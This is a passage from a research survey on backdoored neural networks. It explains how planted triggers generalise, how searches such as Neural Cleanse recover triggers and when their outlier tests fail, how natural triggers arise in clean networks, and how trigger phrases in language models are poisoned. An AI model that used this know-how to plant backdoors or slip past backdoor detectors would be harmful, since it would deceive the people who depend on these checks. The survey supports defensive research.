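Each network was trained on a single trigger and then tested with triggers absent from its training data. The tests covered five image collections, five kinds of network and three poisoning rates, from 0.5% to 5%. In all 75 combinations, the unseen triggers succeeded at least 90% of the time on average. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1% poisoning, they averaged 97.1%, compared with 99.5% for the planted trigger. The largest such gap across the combinations was 5.4 percentage points.

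The researchers chose unseen triggers that stayed close to the planted one in the representation, so these rates don't apply to arbitrary alterations. Random triggers from the same limited range succeeded 75.0% of the time without a check for this closeness and 93.5% with it. Triggers from outside the range averaged 10.1%.

Feng and colleagues treat 10.1% as chance. But their definition of attack success excludes images from the target class, so a trigger with no effect should succeed only about 1% of the time. Either the triggers outside the range still had a slight effect, or this test counted target-class images after all.

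Most of the unchecked triggers must have flipped the predictions for some test images and left the others unchanged. Their success rates averaged 75.0%, with a reported standard deviation between triggers of 9.9 percentage points. If three quarters of the triggers had worked on every image and the rest on none, the average would have been the same, but the standard deviation would have been about 43 points.

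## Why recovered triggers can be smaller than the planted one

The experiments described so far start from the planted trigger and change it. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead starts from the trained network and searches for a trigger, and most later search methods build on it. In all six backdoored networks they tested, the recovered trigger was smaller than the planted one, in one case less than a tenth of its size. Each recovered trigger still succeeded on more than 97.5% of images.

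### How Neural Cleanse works

If a planted trigger of size 16 sends every image to the "truck" class, the smallest pattern that does this has a size of 16 or less. A class without a backdoor has no such limit, and a pattern for it usually has to be much larger to override what the images show. An unusually small pattern therefore suggests a backdoor.

The search uses the blending formula for image triggers, but the mask m and the pattern Δ are now unknown. For a class t, it looks for the values that minimise

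ℓ(t, f(x')) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x') is the network's output for an image with the candidate trigger added, and ℓ is a loss that is small when the network gives class t a high probability. The size of the trigger, |m|, is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavily size counts.

1. For one class, the search changes the mask and pattern in small steps that lower this total. Wang and colleagues adjust λ along the way so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in the class.
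2. It repeats this for every class, which gives one candidate trigger per class.
3. An outlier test checks whether any candidate is much smaller than the others.

The outlier test computes an anomaly index for each class. It takes the distance between the size of the class's candidate and the median size, then divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all these distances. The factor of 1.4826 makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its candidate is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

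Suppose the ten candidates for a ten-class network have sizes 12, 48, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 66 and 70. The median size is 59 and the median distance from it is 5.5, or 8.15 after scaling. The smallest candidate is 47 below the median, so its index is 47 / 8.15, or about 5.8. The next smallest has an index of 1.3.

In the real tests, the highest index was above 3 in every backdoored network and below 2 in every clean one. The test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in one face-recognition network and one of the 2,622 in another.

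### Planted and recovered sizes

| Network | Planted size | Planted trigger's success | Recovered size | Recovered size as a share of planted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 16 | 99.9% | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 97.4% | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 97.2% | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 97.0% | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 99.9% | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 97.6% | 574.24 | 16% |

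The last four networks recognise faces. Wang and colleagues poisoned the training data of the first four to plant a trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner. The recovered triggers appeared in the same corner and looked roughly like the square. On MNIST and PubFig several pixels were missing, and in the networks for colour images many pixels were not white.

The last two networks came from an earlier study of a different method, Trojan Attack. In this method, the attacker designs a trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible, so that those neurons can be tied to the target class. The triggers recovered from these two networks did not look like the planted ones and appeared in a different part of the image.

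A recovered trigger can be smaller than the planted one because it has fewer pixels, fainter pixels, or both. The recovered MNIST trigger's size of 12.00, for example, could come from 12 opaque pixels or from all 16 at opacity 0.75.

### Why part of a trigger can be enough

Nothing in the search favors keeping a pixel that isn't needed to change the label. This invented example shows the total for three versions of a white square, with λ = 0.01. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the target class's probability.

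| Opaque pixels | Probability of the target class | Loss | Size penalty | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 99.99% | 0.000 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| 12 | 99.5% | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.08 | 0.591 |

Removing the first four pixels from the full square barely changes the loss and lowers the penalty by 0.04. Removing another four brings many images close to the decision boundary, and the loss rises far more than the penalty falls. The 12-pixel version therefore has the lowest sum of loss and penalty of the three. The search removes the first four pixels because the full square gives most images a larger margin for the target class than misclassification requires.

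The fading experiments by Lin and colleagues allow a rough check of this account. Interpolating between their measurements gives 99% success at an opacity of about 0.79 for the MNIST network trained on an opaque white square. Fading a square of size 16 to that opacity would reduce its size to 12.6, close to the 12.00 that Wang and colleagues recovered. The networks and squares were different, so the match may be partly luck, but an opaque square does seem to be stronger than it needs to be by about this much.

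The trigger recovered on PubFig had 30% of the planted trigger's size, which fading alone cannot explain. Cutting away part of the planted trigger would be unlikely to work as well. When Lian and colleagues tested networks on only one of the four bars used in training, the best bar typically kept about a fifth of the whole trigger's success. But the search can choose any set of pixels and give each one the colour that affects the network most. The planted PubFig trigger was also a uniformly white square 24 pixels wide, so many of its pixels probably carried much the same information.

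### Did the network learn only part of the trigger?

A recovered trigger might also be small because the network never learned the rest of the planted one. Wang and colleagues suggest both that a network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes redundant pixels.

Their measurements of neurons help separate the two. They identified the 1% of neurons in the layer before the output that were most involved in the backdoor. The attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in that layer to zero. The table gives the average activation of the identified neurons. The last column is the rise caused by the recovered trigger as a share of the rise caused by the planted one.

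| Network | Clean images | With recovered trigger | With planted trigger | Share of the planted trigger's rise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 85% |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 87% |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 84% |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 68% |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 40% |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 45% |

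The planted trigger activated these neurons more than the recovered trigger did in all six networks. If the networks had ignored the parts missing from the recovered triggers, both triggers should have activated the neurons equally. The missing parts therefore seem to contribute to the backdoor's signal, even though the recovered triggers change the label without them. The comparison somewhat favours the planted trigger, because Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen the neurons by their response to it.

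Partial learning better explains some other backdoors. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues tested a new search on four networks with WaNet backdoors, whose planted trigger slightly warps the whole image. In each network, the search found a much smaller pattern for the target class than for the others, with anomaly indices from 2.25 to 3.15. After inspecting the results, they concluded that the networks had picked up simple features such as curly lines. The networks had apparently learned to respond to something that both the warping and a small pattern can produce.

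### Did the search find a different shortcut?

A third possibility is that the recovered trigger is unrelated to the planted one. A network with millions of parameters may have other weaknesses, and the search accepts any pattern that works.

The triggers recovered for the white squares do not appear to be unrelated shortcuts. They were in the same corner as the planted squares, and when Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on GTSRB from 4 to 16 pixels wide, the recovered trigger grew too, which an unrelated shortcut would not be expected to do. Once the square was more than 14 pixels wide, the recovered trigger was about as large as those for classes without a backdoor, and the outlier test missed it.

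Retraining gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues briefly retrained each network on clean images, adding the recovered trigger to a fifth of the images but keeping the correct labels. In the four networks with white-square triggers, this cut the planted trigger's success rate from at least 97% to less than 7%. The same retraining without any trigger left its success rate above 93%. Learning to ignore the recovered trigger made these networks ignore the planted one too, which suggests that both triggers relied on largely the same learned rule.

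The evidence from the two Trojan Attack networks is less clear. Retraining on clean images alone reduced the planted trigger's success to 10.9% in one and 0% in the other, so we can learn little from retraining about whether the planted and recovered triggers share a rule. Switching off neurons did distinguish the two triggers in Trojan Square. When 30% of the neurons in one layer were switched off, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger, that trigger's success fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. In the GTSRB network, the same step reduced both triggers' success to nearly 0%.

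In Trojan Square, the planted trigger could evidently cause misclassification into the target class through neurons that the recovered trigger hardly used. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Trojan Attack tying a few chosen neurons to the target class, which also affects other neurons. As a result, a wider range of patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search looks for the smallest of them.

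### Many patterns activate the same backdoor

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 network and ran the trigger search many times from different random starting points. The recovered triggers varied widely, and the working patterns formed a continuous set in the space of all possible 3-by-3 triggers. Many of the recovered triggers had a higher success rate than the planted one.

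All these patterns were 3 by 3 pixels, so a size penalty cannot explain why they differed from the planted trigger, and removing redundant pixels cannot explain why some worked better than the original. The network had learned a rule that some other patterns fit even better than the planted trigger does. This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the most effective trigger may differ slightly from the planted one.

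A single recovered trigger may therefore be a poor guide to the planted one. Qiao and colleagues compared two ways of removing backdoors by retraining. Before retraining, the planted triggers succeeded between 92.3% and 99.8% of the time. Retraining the network to ignore one recovered trigger left the planted trigger's success rate between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the trigger. Retraining on patterns drawn from the whole set reduced it to between 1.2% and 5.9%.

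Wang and colleagues had more success with a single recovered trigger than Qiao and colleagues did. Even when the planted square had randomly coloured pixels, retraining reduced the attack's success rate to below 4.2%. Qiao and colleagues placed the trigger at a random position in each image, while Wang and colleagues used a fixed corner. The datasets and trigger sizes also differed, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

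#### Alternative triggers without an automatic search

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found alternative triggers with human help. They made a backdoored classifier less sensitive to small amounts of noise, then looked at how images had to change for the classifier to label them differently. The altered images often contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person could choose one of these patches and crop it, or make a plain patch of the same colour, to use as a trigger.

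The patches' colours usually matched those of the planted trigger, except when that trigger was random noise. The patches came from a handful of images but also worked on others. Sun and colleagues report that some worked as well as the planted trigger and others worked better, on networks trained on ImageNet and on networks from TrojAI, a public backdoor-detection competition. A plain patch of colour keeps very little of the original trigger's shape, so these backdoors depended partly on colour.

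Sun and colleagues also applied their method to clean classifiers, where it produced no working triggers. This makes it less likely that the patches exploited a weakness common to all classifiers, although other searches do find working patterns in clean networks. The method depends on human judgement, and they acknowledge that their expertise may have influenced which patches they chose.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *Gradient Shaping* that ordinary backdoors still work when the trigger is very noisy, which helps searches recover a working version of it. They also found that training can narrow this tolerance.

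### The recovered trigger may not be the smallest

Neural Cleanse penalises large triggers, but it does not always find the smallest one that works. Tao and colleagues trace this to the blending formula, which multiplies the mask by the pattern. Where the mask is 0.05, changing the pattern's brightness by 100 levels changes the image by only 5, which gives the search little information about which colour would work there. If the colour is wrong, raising the mask at that pixel does not help.

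The search can stop at a trigger that no small step improves, even though a much smaller one exists. Tao and colleagues found that the search tends to leave many faint pixels that look unimportant individually but are necessary for the trigger to work.

Their own search drops the mask and directly adjusts how much each pixel becomes brighter or darker. On one backdoored TrojAI network, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger that changed 381 pixels, while the new search found one that changed 86. On another, the numbers were 616 and 351. These figures count every changed pixel equally, so they are not comparable with the mask sizes Wang and colleagues reported. The recovered size therefore depends on the search as well as on the backdoor, and a trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse only puts an upper limit on the size of the smallest working trigger.

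### Recovery when the planted trigger fails

Lin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on networks trained with a white square as the trigger at different opacities, apparently on CIFAR-10. The table gives the planted trigger's success rate at its training opacity, and the average size and anomaly index of the recovered trigger. The last column comes from a second set of searches in the same study.

| Training opacity | Planted trigger's success | Recovered size | Anomaly index | Recovered size, second set |
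|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 9.8% | 593 | 2.1 | 592 |
| 0.3 | 11.8% | 593 | 1.8 | 588 |
| 0.4 | 67.7% | 405 | 25.1 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 95.1% | 261 | 70.1 | 166 |
| 0.6 | 98.3% | 212 | 50.1 | 172 |
| 0.7 | 99.2% | 241 | 39.6 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 279 | 41.8 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 99.4% | 260 | 39.8 | 334 |
| 1.0 | 99.7% | 341 | 29.8 | 275 |

In the first set of searches, the recovered trigger succeeded on practically 100% of images at every training opacity.

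These recovered triggers were probably larger than the planted one. The smallest average size, 166, is equivalent to an opaque square almost 13 pixels wide, and a size of 593 is equivalent to more than half of a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues give the white square's width only for MNIST, where it was 3 pixels, and none of their picture triggers on CIFAR-10 was wider than 10 pixels. So a recovered trigger can also be larger than the planted one. One possible explanation is that the search stopped too early, a problem Tao and colleagues describe.

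The recovered size also depends on the search objective. Lin and colleagues tried a version of Neural Cleanse that tests both each candidate trigger and a fainter copy of it. This version recovered smaller triggers at every training opacity, such as one of size 88 instead of 166 at opacity 0.5. But it also found smaller patterns for the other classes, so the target class usually stood out less.

As training opacity increases from 0.6 to 1.0, the recovered size tends to rise, from 212 to 341 in the first set of searches and from 172 to 275 in the second. This fits the fading results, where networks trained on a more opaque square needed a more opaque one to activate the backdoor. However, the individual sizes are unreliable. For example, at opacity 0.9 the first set averages 260, with a reported spread of 137.

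#### What this means for identifying the planted trigger

At training opacities of 0.2 and 0.3, the planted trigger had almost no effect, with success rates close to the 10% floor. The search still recovered a trigger that worked nearly every time. Lin and colleagues treat this as a successful recovery and conclude that backdoors from weaker training triggers are easier to detect.

Their figures also allow a less favourable reading. Neural Cleanse adjusts each candidate pattern until almost all images reach the chosen class, even for classes without a backdoor, so a success rate near 100% shows only that the recovered pattern works. At opacities of 0.2 and 0.3, the anomaly indices were 2.1 and 1.8, on either side of the threshold of 2, while every other network in that set of searches had an index of at least 25. In the second set they were 2.8 and 3.2, slightly above the threshold. The recovered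 patterns were therefore only a little smaller than expected for a class without a backdoor.

The two networks may still have learned a weak link between the square and the target class. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the network trained at opacity 0.2 responded weakly to a fully opaque square. A search can use any opacity, so it could have strengthened a trigger that was too faint to work as planted. It could equally have found an unrelated pattern, and the success rates are consistent with both explanations.

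Wang and colleagues had better grounds for linking their recovered triggers to the planted white squares, because the position matched and retraining on one disabled the other. The retraining test would not help with the two faintest squares, because their attack success was already so low that retraining could hardly reduce it further.

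## Natural triggers and accidental activation

A pattern can change the label a network gives an image even if nobody chose the pattern for that purpose. Accidental activation occurs when an ordinary object resembles a backdoored network's planted trigger closely enough to activate the backdoor. For example, a headband may activate a backdoor whose trigger is a bandana. Accidental activation depends on how precisely the network learned the planted trigger. Natural triggers are patterns that push almost any image into one class in a network trained only on clean data. They come from what the network learned about ordinary images.

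### Wearable objects as planted triggers

Accidental activation is mainly a problem for physical triggers, because everyday objects have many lookalikes. The face-recognition study *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* tested seven objects as triggers. The researchers took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 of them without a trigger object. They adapted three existing face-recognition networks to identify the ten people, with poisoned photographs making up 25% of the training data. They repeated each test with every volunteer as the target class. The table gives the average attack success.

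| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |
| No object | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The earrings did worse because of where people wear them. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, success on VGG16 rose to 99%. When they moved the other triggers down to the neck, success fell to 81% for the sunglasses and 72% for the bandana.

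Training with the earrings also caused errors on photographs without a trigger. DenseNet's clean accuracy fell to 63%, and the backdoored networks tended to give the misclassified faces the target label. The researchers think the networks had linked some facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target class, because the earrings were outside the area the networks relied on. A face without a trigger could then activate the backdoor. This bias toward the target label may also have inflated DenseNet's 85% success with the earrings.

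Networks trained on digitally inserted copies of the sunglasses and the bandana responded to the real objects about as well as to the copies. Attack success also stayed high after blurring, compression and added noise. In frames from new videos of volunteers wearing the bandana, the attack succeeded 95% of the time. A network that still responds to a trigger after such changes may also respond to other objects that look like the trigger.

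### When a similar accessory activates the backdoor

The researchers measured accidental activation by photographing volunteers in 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery. They tested the photos on networks with bandana or sunglasses backdoors, and also tested the sunglasses networks with 15 other pairs of sunglasses.

| Planted trigger | Objects tested | How often they activated the backdoor |
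|---|---|---|
| Bandana | 26 accessories | Above 50% for more than half of them |
| Sunglasses | 26 accessories | 20% on average |
| Sunglasses | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 0% for all but one pair |
| Sunglasses, after removing people with eyeglasses from training | 26 accessories | Above 50% on average |
| Sunglasses, after removing people with eyeglasses from training | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | 100% for every pair |

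The sunglasses backdoor was so selective at first because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in the clean training photographs. The network learned from these photographs that glasses in general do not indicate the target class. Without them, it could fit the training data by treating any glasses as the trigger. Removing the three people also reduced the number of classes from ten to seven, but this is unlikely to explain a rise from almost nothing to 100%.

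The eyeglasses also help explain why, in the first results, other sunglasses activated the backdoor less often than the unrelated accessories did. The clean photographs included people wearing glasses, labeled correctly, but perhaps nobody wearing a mask or scarf. Some accessories also hide much of the face, which could cause errors even in a clean network. The researchers report these rates only for backdoored networks, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the 20%.

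The bandana results support the same explanation. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas reduced accidental activation for most accessories, though not to zero. As with incomplete triggers, the correctly labelled training images strongly influence how exact the trigger has to be.

Lookalikes could also make it harder to work out which object is the planted trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that lists accessories likely to be the trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The planted trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. The paper calls such triggers natural only because they look ordinary, since an attacker still plants them.

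### Objects that become triggers only after relabelling

The term "natural backdoor dataset", from *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, uses "natural" in yet another way. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to study physical triggers without photographing thousands of scenes themselves, so they searched two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear beside many other objects. In Open Images, for example, jeans appear in photographs of guitars, motorcycles, skateboards and horses.

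The jeans in these photographs become a trigger only if somebody gives the photographs a false label and trains a network on them. Wenger and colleagues tested this with three objects from Open Images: wheels, jeans and chairs. Networks trained without relabelled photographs had an average clean accuracy of 79%, and the objects never produced the target label. Networks trained with them had a clean accuracy of 72%, and the objects produced the target label 68% of the time.

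This is well below the rates for most of the wearable triggers. One likely reason is that jeans and chairs vary between photographs, while each volunteer wore the same bandana. The researchers excluded objects such as human eyes and hands, which could easily appear in a picture by chance and activate the backdoor. Jeans and chairs are also common, so a backdoor that used them would probably have the same problem.

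### Working triggers in clean networks

Natural triggers, as the term is used here, need no relabelling. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 networks downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues), the later version of the study, calls them inherent backdoors. It reports the same total for 54 networks, 40 for images and 14 for text, and leaves out two that analyse program code.

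In Tao and colleagues' simplest example, a patch covering 0.9% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels, made a clean VGG16 network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one target class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the baseline rate is only about 0.1%. For comparison, they show a planted patch from another study that covered 4.6% of the image, about five times the area, and conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit.

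The comparison favours the natural patch, however, because a search adapted that patch to the network. An attacker chose the size of the planted patch, which may be larger than necessary. Searches of backdoored networks also often recover triggers smaller than the planted ones. A fairer test would compare the natural patch with the smallest trigger the same search could find in the backdoored network.

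#### How the search works

Tao and colleagues started from 20 published backdoor attacks and looked for a natural counterpart to each. Their search works like Neural Cleanse but penalises size differently. It minimises

ℓ(t, f(g(x))) + λ·k·(d/β)^b

Here g(x) is the image with the candidate trigger, d is the distance between the original and altered images, and β is the largest distance allowed. The first term is the same loss as in Neural Cleanse. The constants λ and k set the weight of the second term, and b > 1 sets how steeply it rises.

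For example, with k = 1 and b = 10, a change half as large as the limit adds a penalty of 0.001 before weighting by λ. A change at the limit adds 1, and one 20% above it adds 6.2. The penalty therefore stays small until a change nears the limit, whereas Neural Cleanse penalizes every increase in size. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type.

For local changes, g is the usual blending formula, except that the mask and the pattern may depend on the image. For changes of colour or texture, g converts the image into a list of features, alters them and converts them back into an image. Tao and colleagues group the image triggers into four categories by how they measure d. The table gives average success on 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, using the best of the five or six target classes tried on each network.

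| What the limit applies to | Type of trigger | Average success |
|---|---|---:|
| Number of changed pixels | Fixed patch | 88.3% |
| Number of changed pixels | Patch that moves and varies with the image | 83.6% |
| Number of changed pixels | Small pattern computed for each image | 57.7% |
| Number of changed pixels | Half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Straight-line distance in pixel values | Slight warping | 31.5% |
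| Straight-line distance in pixel values | Faint pattern over the whole image | 95.5% |
| Largest change to any pixel | Transparent overlay | 86.4% |
| Largest change to any pixel | Reflection | 79.7% |
| Largest change to any pixel | Wave pattern | 68.7% |
| Distance between features | Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Distance between features | Sunrise colours | 89.8% |

These rates include images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would still score about 10%. The warping trigger shifted only about 24% of the images from other classes to the target class. Tao and colleagues conclude that this trigger has no natural counterpart, because real scenes do not contain such distortions.

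The highest rate in the table is the least surprising, because "airplane" is a reasonable answer when half of a car picture has been replaced with half of an airplane. Tao and colleagues' definition of a backdoor requires that people still see the original class, but the search cannot check this and relies on the distance limit, which was half the image for this type of trigger.

The total of 315 also depends on how widely Tao and colleagues searched. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, and the best of three existing searches found 65, all of them patches. Sun and colleagues' method, which had produced no working triggers on clean classifiers in the original study, reached only about 2% success on a clean ImageNet network. A search that finds no natural triggers therefore does not rule out triggers that another search could find. Tao and colleagues also found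 a new type of natural backdoor, a change to the image's fine detail that looks like raindrops or ripples. It succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across the 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

### Where natural triggers come from

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training images, including details that people would ignore. If a texture or colour occurs mostly in pictures of one class, the network can treat it as evidence for that class. A high concentration of that texture may then outweigh the rest of the picture. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that may learn to recognise grass instead of cows because the cows always appear on grass.

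Some natural triggers look like part of the target class. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. Adding the patch to pictures of hummingbirds made a clean ImageNet network label 78% of them "junco". The two birds are similar enough that a few features separate them, and a small patch can supply those features.

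Tao and colleagues tested the training data, the network's design and the training procedure as possible causes. If the data were the main cause, a trigger found on one network should also work on others trained on the same data. They searched for triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tried them on five more with different designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one kind succeeded only around half the time on some networks.

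They also trained three networks on separate random selections of 80% of the training images. A patch found on one network succeeded on 81% to 96% of the relevant images when they tried it on another. All the patches were mainly blue, which suggests that the networks had learned a similar rule. But any two selections share at least three quarters of their images, so the test provides little evidence about whether patches would transfer between networks trained on truly different data.

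Success also depended on the network's design. Triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on a vision transformer, but one trigger found on the transformer succeeded 80.4% of the time there and 72.4% on ResNet-50. The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 triggers looked like random pixels. Many networks probably use recognisable features of a class, whereas an arbitrary-looking pattern may exploit details of one design. Changes to the training procedure had less effect. Training on smaller batches of images lowered success by around 20 percentage points, but the triggers still worked on roughly half the images or more.

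These results make the training data the most likely main cause, as Tao and colleagues conclude, but the results do not show which features are responsible. One could test a suspected feature, such as the blue colour, directly by removing it from the target class's training images and checking whether the trigger still works.

Some further evidence comes from an attempt to repair a CIFAR-10 network. Tao and colleagues retrained it on images that carried natural patches but kept their correct labels. The attack success rate with new patches fell from 95.0% to 26.9%, and clean accuracy fell by two percentage points. The success rate with half of another picture stayed at 100%. The network could learn to ignore small misleading details, but ignoring half an airplane would have made it worse at recognising airplanes.

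### Natural triggers and adversarial patches

Researchers knew that clean networks had such weaknesses before anyone called them natural backdoors. A universal adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern that makes a clean network misclassify most images. Tao and colleagues distinguish it from a natural backdoor because it has no chosen target class, changes only pixel values, and must be almost invisible. These differences separate it from many natural triggers, such as colour filters.

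They do not distinguish the VGG16 patch from a universal adversarial patch, a visible pattern found by searching on a clean network. Such a patch can also send almost any image to one chosen class. For fixed patches, "natural trigger" and "universal adversarial patch" therefore mean the same thing. "Natural backdoor" is broader because it also covers filters, reflections and patterns that vary with the image.

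An adversarial patch can look like an ordinary object. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues searched artificially generated pictures of flowers for ones that fooled clean ImageNet networks. The patches covered 10% to 20% of the image. Four of them each caused 94.1% to 95.1% of the 50,000 validation images to be classified as a chosen class, such as "pineapple" or "conch".

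Flowers in general did not have this effect. Doan and colleagues also tried 256 randomly chosen flower pictures, each covering about 20% of the image. These raised the average share of wrong labels from 21.1% to 30.5% on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and from 5.3% to 6.0% on a face-recognition network. These figures count every wrong label, so success for any one target class would be lower. The results varied little between flowers, so none of the 256 stood out as a trigger. A clean network can have many natural triggers, but one is unlikely to appear in an image by chance, because the patterns that work are a tiny share of all possible patterns.

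The main practical difference between natural and planted triggers is how much choice the attacker has. By poisoning the training data, an attacker can teach the network to respond to almost any object chosen in advance. Without tampering with training, the attacker has to find a pattern that the network already responds to.

Patches found by search and planted patches may also respond differently to alterations. The search that found the best flower patch for "conch" always put it in the lower right corner, yet the patch succeeded on 91.8% to 96.5% of images across nine positions, while a planted patch on CIFAR-10 could fail after moving two or three pixels. However, the flower was much larger relative to the image, and Doan and colleagues note that some earlier adversarial patches, which looked like noise, also lost much of their success after a slight shift. A recognisable pattern may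 therefore tolerate movement better than an arbitrary one, whether or not anybody planted it.

### Why a clean baseline is needed

Natural triggers complicate the search for planted ones, because a high success rate doesn't prove that anyone planted the trigger. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on unpoisoned classes in backdoored CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and still recovered triggers with near-perfect success. The CIFAR-10 trigger resembled an airplane, and the network labelled the images "airplane".

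Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes across classes, which fails if a natural trigger is as small as a planted one. Liu and colleagues describe a clean network from the TrojAI competition that had to distinguish two road signs, both blue octagons with different symbols in the middle. A copy of one small symbol was enough to make the network classify one sign as the other, and two search methods wrongly reported a backdoor.

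Such errors were common. Up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in that round of the competition had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The number of false alarms also depended on the largest trigger the search would accept. The planted patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, a search called ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of the clean networks. Lowering the limit reduces false alarms, but the search then misses larger planted triggers.

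The most direct remedy is to run the same search on clean networks with the same design and similar training data. If the search recovers equally small and successful triggers there, its result on the suspect network is not evidence of a backdoor. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Lin and colleagues trained on very faint squares, this baseline would help show whether the recovered triggers were related to the square.

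The owner often has only the suspect network, so Lukas and Kerschbaum make a substitute baseline by retraining a copy on a small set of trusted images, which is meant to remove any planted backdoor. They then look for a pattern that changes the suspect network's labels but leaves the retrained copy's labels correct. A natural trigger should usually work on both networks, because they are otherwise very similar. If the planted backdoor survives the retraining, its trigger will also work on both and look natural.

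Liu and colleagues instead examine what a recovered trigger does inside the network. Suppose it turns hummingbirds into juncos.

1. They find the smallest set of neurons that separates the two birds. Copying these neurons' activations from junco images to hummingbird images changes the label to "junco", and copying them the other way changes it back.
2. They find the corresponding set for hummingbirds with and without the trigger.
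3. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger works through the ordinary differences between the birds, and they classify it as natural. If not, they treat it as planted.

On networks from three rounds of the competition, this removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms from ABS but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%. Some of these errors may be hard to avoid, because an attacker can plant a trigger that shares features with the target class.

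## Partial and altered triggers in language models

A trigger for a language model is usually a word or phrase. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. A trigger phrase can change in several ways between training and use, although it cannot be faded like an image.

| Change to the phrase "James Bond" | Example | Closest change to an image trigger |
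|---|---|---|
| A word is missing | "James" | Covering part of it |
| Other words come between | "James Super Bond" | Moving its pieces apart |
| The order changes | "Bond James" | Flipping it |
| A similar word replaces one | "Jim Bond" | Fading it |
| The phrase is elsewhere in the prompt | At the end, not the start | Moving it |

Replacing a word with a similar one resembles fading because of how models represent words. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens that people use in similar ways tend to have similar embeddings. An experimenter can also blend two embeddings directly:

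e' = (1 − α)·e + α·t

Here e is the embedding of an ordinary token, t is the embedding of the trigger token, and α runs from 0 to 1, like opacity in the image experiments by Lin and colleagues. A blend halfway between two embeddings normally matches no real token, so researchers can use it to test how a model responds to a weakened trigger, but it cannot occur in a typed prompt.

Some text triggers have no fixed wording. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists combinations of topics, the content of a retrieved web page, and information that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Even deciding what counts as part of such a trigger is difficult.

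### One name, cut and rearranged

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic test of a partial trigger phrase. The researchers trained three small language models to classify text, for example by whether a film review was positive or negative. They inserted "James Bond" into 150 of the roughly 5,000 training examples, which came from ten tasks, and changed the labels of those 150 to wrong ones. They then measured attack success on classification tasks the models had not seen in training.

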